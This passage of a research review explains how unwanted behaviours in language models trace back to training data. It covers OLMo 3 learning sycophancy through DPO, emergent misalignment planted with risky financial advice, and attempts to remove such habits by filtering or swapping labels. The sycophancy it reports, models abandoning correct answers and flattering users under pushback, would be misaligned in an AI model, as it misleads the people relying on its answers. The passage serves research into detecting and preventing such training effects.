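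The $30 doesn't include the cost of building the probe. To find the 150 useful requests, Xiao and Aranguri had two models each answer 8,000 requests, 100 times with the formatting instruction and 100 times without it. GPT-5-mini then scored all 3.2 million answers. The gradient method needs the same 150 requests, but the judge doesn't. For a second habit in the same model, a developer using the probe would have to repeat this search, while one using the judge would have to write a new prompt and run the judge over the data again.

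All three methods also need someone to notice the habit first. Xiao and Aranguri tried to find habits automatically by grouping test prompts and training pairs with similar differences. One group showed a general rise in compliance with harmful requests, but Xiao and Aranguri don't claim that the grouping alone would have revealed the role of formatting instructions.

### Sycophancy: 60,000 pairs removed without effect

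Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, used the same kind of probe to study a different habit, sycophancy, in the newer model OLMo 3 7B. They asked 1,000 factual multiple-choice questions that the model answers correctly, then objected in one of 11 ways, such as "Are you sure?" The sycophancy rate, the share of cases in which the model switched to a wrong answer, was 12 percent before DPO and 32 percent after.

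Removing up to 60,000 of the roughly 260,000 pairs, starting with those the probe ranked highest, did not lower the rate. The pairs contain almost nothing resembling the habit. Only 4 percent are conversations with more than one turn, and the user corrects a fact in just 11 pairs, justifiably each time. A language-model judge found agreement with the user's stance in 5.9 percent of preferred answers and 6.4 percent of rejected ones.

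The signal came from which models had written the answers. For about half of the data, Qwen3-32B had written every preferred answer and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B every rejected one. The larger model was 22.5 times as sycophantic as the smaller one. Blank and colleagues trained 15 new versions with other pairs of source models and found that the logarithm of this ratio explained 76 percent of the variation in the trained model's sycophancy. DPO trains a model toward whatever distinguishes the preferred answers from the rejected ones, and here that included traces of the larger model's tendencies that are not visible in any single answer.

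Blank and colleagues reversed all the labels in the half of the data written by the two Qwen models, rather than only those on the pairs the probe flagged. Training on that half gave a sycophancy rate of 35 percent with the original labels and 0.6 percent with the reversed ones, well below the rate before DPO. So swapping can remove even a widespread habit if it covers every pair, but the model then also learns to prefer the tiny model's answers in every other respect. They don't report how this affected its general ability.

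Swapping only the flagged 60,000 pairs would probably have failed. The researchers found that about 75,000 randomly chosen pairs were enough to produce the full habit. If each swapped pair cancels one normal pair, 60,000 swaps would leave a net 140,000 normal pairs out of 260,000, still far above 75,000. Getting below that number would take more than 92,000 swaps, over a third of the data. This estimate assumes that every pair carries about the same amount of signal, which is consistent with the probe's failure.

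One recommended way to prevent the problem is to choose source models with similar sycophancy, for example by letting a judge pick the best answers from a large pool. Training on only the half of the data made that way raised sycophancy less than half as much as training on all of it.

### Broad habits in supervised fine-tuning

In a 2026 Alignment Forum post, Rosser and Lee, working with Josh Engels and Neel Nanda, reported similar failures in supervised fine-tuning, an earlier training stage. This stage uses single answers, so there were no pairs to swap and they tested removing and editing data. They fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on 25,000 examples and looked at seven habits, including heavy use of bold text, presenting both sides of a question, a liberal lean, telling users that their feelings are valid, and refusing harmful requests.

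For each habit, researchers ranked the training examples with a probe, a language-model judge, an activation-based method and a gradient-based method. Removing the top 10 or 25 percent and retraining generally worked no better than removing random examples, except on refusal. Fewer than 0.2 percent of the examples contained any form of "your feelings are valid", yet removing a targeted 10 percent did not make the model use the phrase less. Deleting every bold marker from the training data didn't reduce its use of bold text either.

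The same methods worked when Rosser and Lee added the harmful examples themselves. They mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless conversations, then used each method to remove 6,000 examples. Training on risky financial advice can make a model give harmful answers on unrelated subjects, which researchers call emergent misalignment.

| Method | Share of removed examples that were risky advice | Misaligned answers after retraining |
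|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | – | 18.7% |
| Random | 50% | 13.9% |
| Gradient method | 71% | 12.2% |
| Activation method | 68% | 6.1% |
| Probe | 76% | 2.7% |
| Language-model judge | 97% | 0.0% |

The judge removed nearly all the risky advice, and the misalignment disappeared. The gradient method flagged bad examples slightly more precisely than the activation method, but filtering with it left twice as many misaligned answers, so either some examples matter much more than others or results vary a lot between training runs. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (*Concept Influence*, 2026) also cut planted misalignment substantially by filtering. In both studies, half of the training data was bad in a single recognisable way, so these tests are much easier than finding the source of a habit that arose naturally.

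### Why some habits resist repair

Rosser and Lee offer two explanations for the failures. A habit may come from weak signals spread across the whole dataset, as with sycophancy in OLMo 3. Or the base model may already have the habit, and fine-tuning only brings it out. OLMo 3's pretraining text includes chatbot conversations, so almost any further training that makes it act as an assistant could bring out the habits that go with that role.

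Their evidence favours the second explanation for most of the seven habits. Training on coding problems alone produced most of them, although code has nothing to do with politics or feelings. Starting the earlier model's reasoning with the word "Okay" also moved its answers towards those of the fine-tuned model, and for several habits it closed the gap.

Refusal behaved differently. Neither coding problems nor the "Okay" start increased it, but it came back when the coding data included the examples that the probe and the judge had flagged for refusal. The model seems to have learned it from particular examples. But filtering does not always remove a habit learned in fine-tuning. It failed for telling users that their feelings are valid, which also seemed to come partly from fine-tuning.

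All the clear successes on natural data concern refusing or complying with harmful requests. These include the LMArena labels and the OLMo 2 habit, and Wang and colleagues also saw their largest gains on harmful prompts. The likely reason is that the difference is obvious when one answer refuses and the other complies. A detector can find such pairs, a person can tell which label is right, and swapping the labels reverses one clear lesson. None of this is true of a pair in which one answer comes from a slightly more sycophantic model.

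Further work at Goodfire fits this pattern. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, planted traits such as cheerfulness, overconfidence and mentions of goblins by rewriting the answers to 5 percent of the prompts. They then tried to stop DPO from teaching them. One method deletes the words that carry the trait from the training data. The other three leave the data in place and account for the trait in another way:

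- adding a prompt during training that asks for the trait, so that the model need not learn it as a general habit
- shifting the model's activations towards the trait during training, for the same purpose
- subtracting a score for the trait from the reward.

All four methods reduced the planted traits, but deleting words was less reliable for broad traits. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* reports that, on the unaltered OLMo 3 preference data, these methods prevented DPO from weakening the model's refusals of harmful requests. They only partly reduced the model's tendency to invent web links, and did not fully remove its flattery of people who asked nonsensical physics questions.

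Before ranking hundreds of thousands of pairs, a developer could train the model on a part of the data unrelated to the habit, as in the coding test. If the habit still appears, particular bad examples are probably not the cause, and swapping the labels of suspect pairs would mostly damage good data.
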